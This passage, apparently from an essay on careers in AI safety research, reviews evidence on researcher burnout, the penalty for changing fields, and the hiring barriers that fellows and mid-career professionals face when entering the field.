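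The post also cites a survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, in which 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was small and self-selected, and those who considered leaving may not have done so.

Universities may be no better for researchers' mental health. In a discussion under *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, Bene compared the survey with a *Nature* survey in which 51% of 7,600 postdocs had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The two surveys asked different questions, and Bene used GPT to find the academic figures. But if the comparison is roughly right, a burned-out researcher has little reason to expect relief from returning to academia.

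### What researchers lose by changing field

The best statistical evidence on changing fields comes from outside alignment. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that scientists' work has less impact the further they move from their earlier research. This "pivot penalty" appeared across fields, career stages and funding contexts. One likely cause is that researchers who change fields leave behind expertise, reputation and professional contacts.

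Some of the penalty may have other causes. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous assessment of the research, praised its data but offered the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer as alternative explanations. It also said the research had explored too little of the benefits of changing direction. The timing of rewards is relevant to alignment, where a physicist's early papers may take years to find readers.

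Changing fields seems to disadvantage even people who have hardly begun a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examines 171,347 applications to PhD programs at a large public research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to enter a different subject from that of their last degree. The paper measures how far apart the two subjects were by comparing the text of published abstracts, and adjusts for grades, test scores, the applicant's previous university and other differences.

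An average change of field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%. Among students who enrolled, the average field-changer was 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given time, and so tended to take longer. Field-changers published about as much as other students, received about as many citations, and were no more likely to be among the most productive or most cited. The study therefore found no sign of the exceptional "hits" that PIBBSS hopes for from outsiders.

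On these figures, the admission penalty is small and the delay in graduating is more serious. But a PhD program can usually give a neuroscientist extra time to catch up in machine learning, whereas a fellowship ends on schedule.

Staying put can be a disadvantage too. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed more than 5,000 machine learning scientists through the 2010s, when deep learning displaced older statistical methods. Scientists who kept closer to their earlier topics published more, but after 2012 their work had less impact. Those who had been most successful with the old methods were among the slowest to adapt.

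Most scientists in that study made a moderate change that kept some connection to their earlier work. Many alignment fellows do something similar. Clarke took his interest in computational modeling from cancer to language models, and Weil applied tort law to AI companies. Bao and colleagues found that larger changes kept raising impact but lowered output, so a moderate change may be a compromise between impact and output. They limit their claims to a fast shift within one field, and a biologist who enters alignment makes a larger change than that.

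Nobody has measured the pivot penalty for alignment fellows, and citations would be a poor measure because so much alignment work is published on forums. The penalty could also be a reason either to leave or to stay. For a fellow near the end of the program, it is a reason to return to her old field before her contacts there forget her. Two years later, returning would be a second change of field, so the penalty would be a reason to stay.

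### Getting hired from outside

The study of PhD applicants also suggests that having a recommender in the new field may reduce the penalty. For an average change of field, the penalty was about 1.1 percentage points if none of an applicant's recommenders worked in the new field, but only about 0.3 points if at least one did. The difference wasn't statistically significant on the study's main measure of distance, though it was on both alternative measures. The letter may not explain the whole difference, since applicants who can get one have often already worked in the new field.

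In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, and reported that the strongest signal in hiring is having worked directly with someone whose judgement the employer trusts. Ordinary academic references carry little weight because, as one interviewee said, "every professor says their students are brilliant". For a chemist with excellent letters from chemists, a fellowship may be worth doing for the mentor's reference alone.

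The interviews also suggest why there are so few junior jobs even when organisations have money. There aren't many senior researchers, and each can supervise only a few people well, so organisations hire people who need almost no supervision. Some said three months was too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently. An experienced scientist from another discipline may still need a year of guidance in alignment, which these employers say they can't provide.

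Interviews in 2026 with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter AI safety, or had managed to, give the applicants' side. They came from technology, law, government, healthcare, education and other fields, with about 15 years' experience on average. Most hadn't come through a fellowship like PIBBSS, so they are better evidence about getting in than about staying. Their difficulties were mostly practical:

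- One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.
- Nine didn't know which parts of their experience employers cared about. Some employers admitted that their questions about values mainly tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events a candidate had attended.
- Three could afford to do unpaid or poorly paid work on the way in, but knew others who couldn't.
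- Seven reached a point where they no longer felt able to keep trying.

Five had begun building their own projects or organisations instead. If these concern AI safety, their founders are in the field, though a survey of employers would miss them.

Most of the 18 came forward after reading an earlier article about problems with hiring in AI safety, so they probably had more complaints than average. The interviewers also spoke to seven people involved in hiring. One organisation received 670 applications for one job. Another found that some candidates with impressive résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Employers may therefore have had good reasons to reject some people who felt misunderstood.

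Other rejections look more like mistakes. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. Yet the employers MATS interviewed said direct government experience was one of the main things candidates for governance jobs lacked.

Established professionals also have more to lose. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* points out that someone in mid-career may have a partner, children, a professional reputation and a city they like. Besides believing that AI risk is serious, such a person needs a job that uses what they spent ten years learning. A comment under *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* says more generally that some capable candidates eventually go to work in other fields because they have done as much as they can and need a job.

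In a discussion of how to recruit more mid-career professionals, one commenter suggested that the difficulty of entering the field might be useful because it selects for very committed people, but conceded that family obligations can stop even them.
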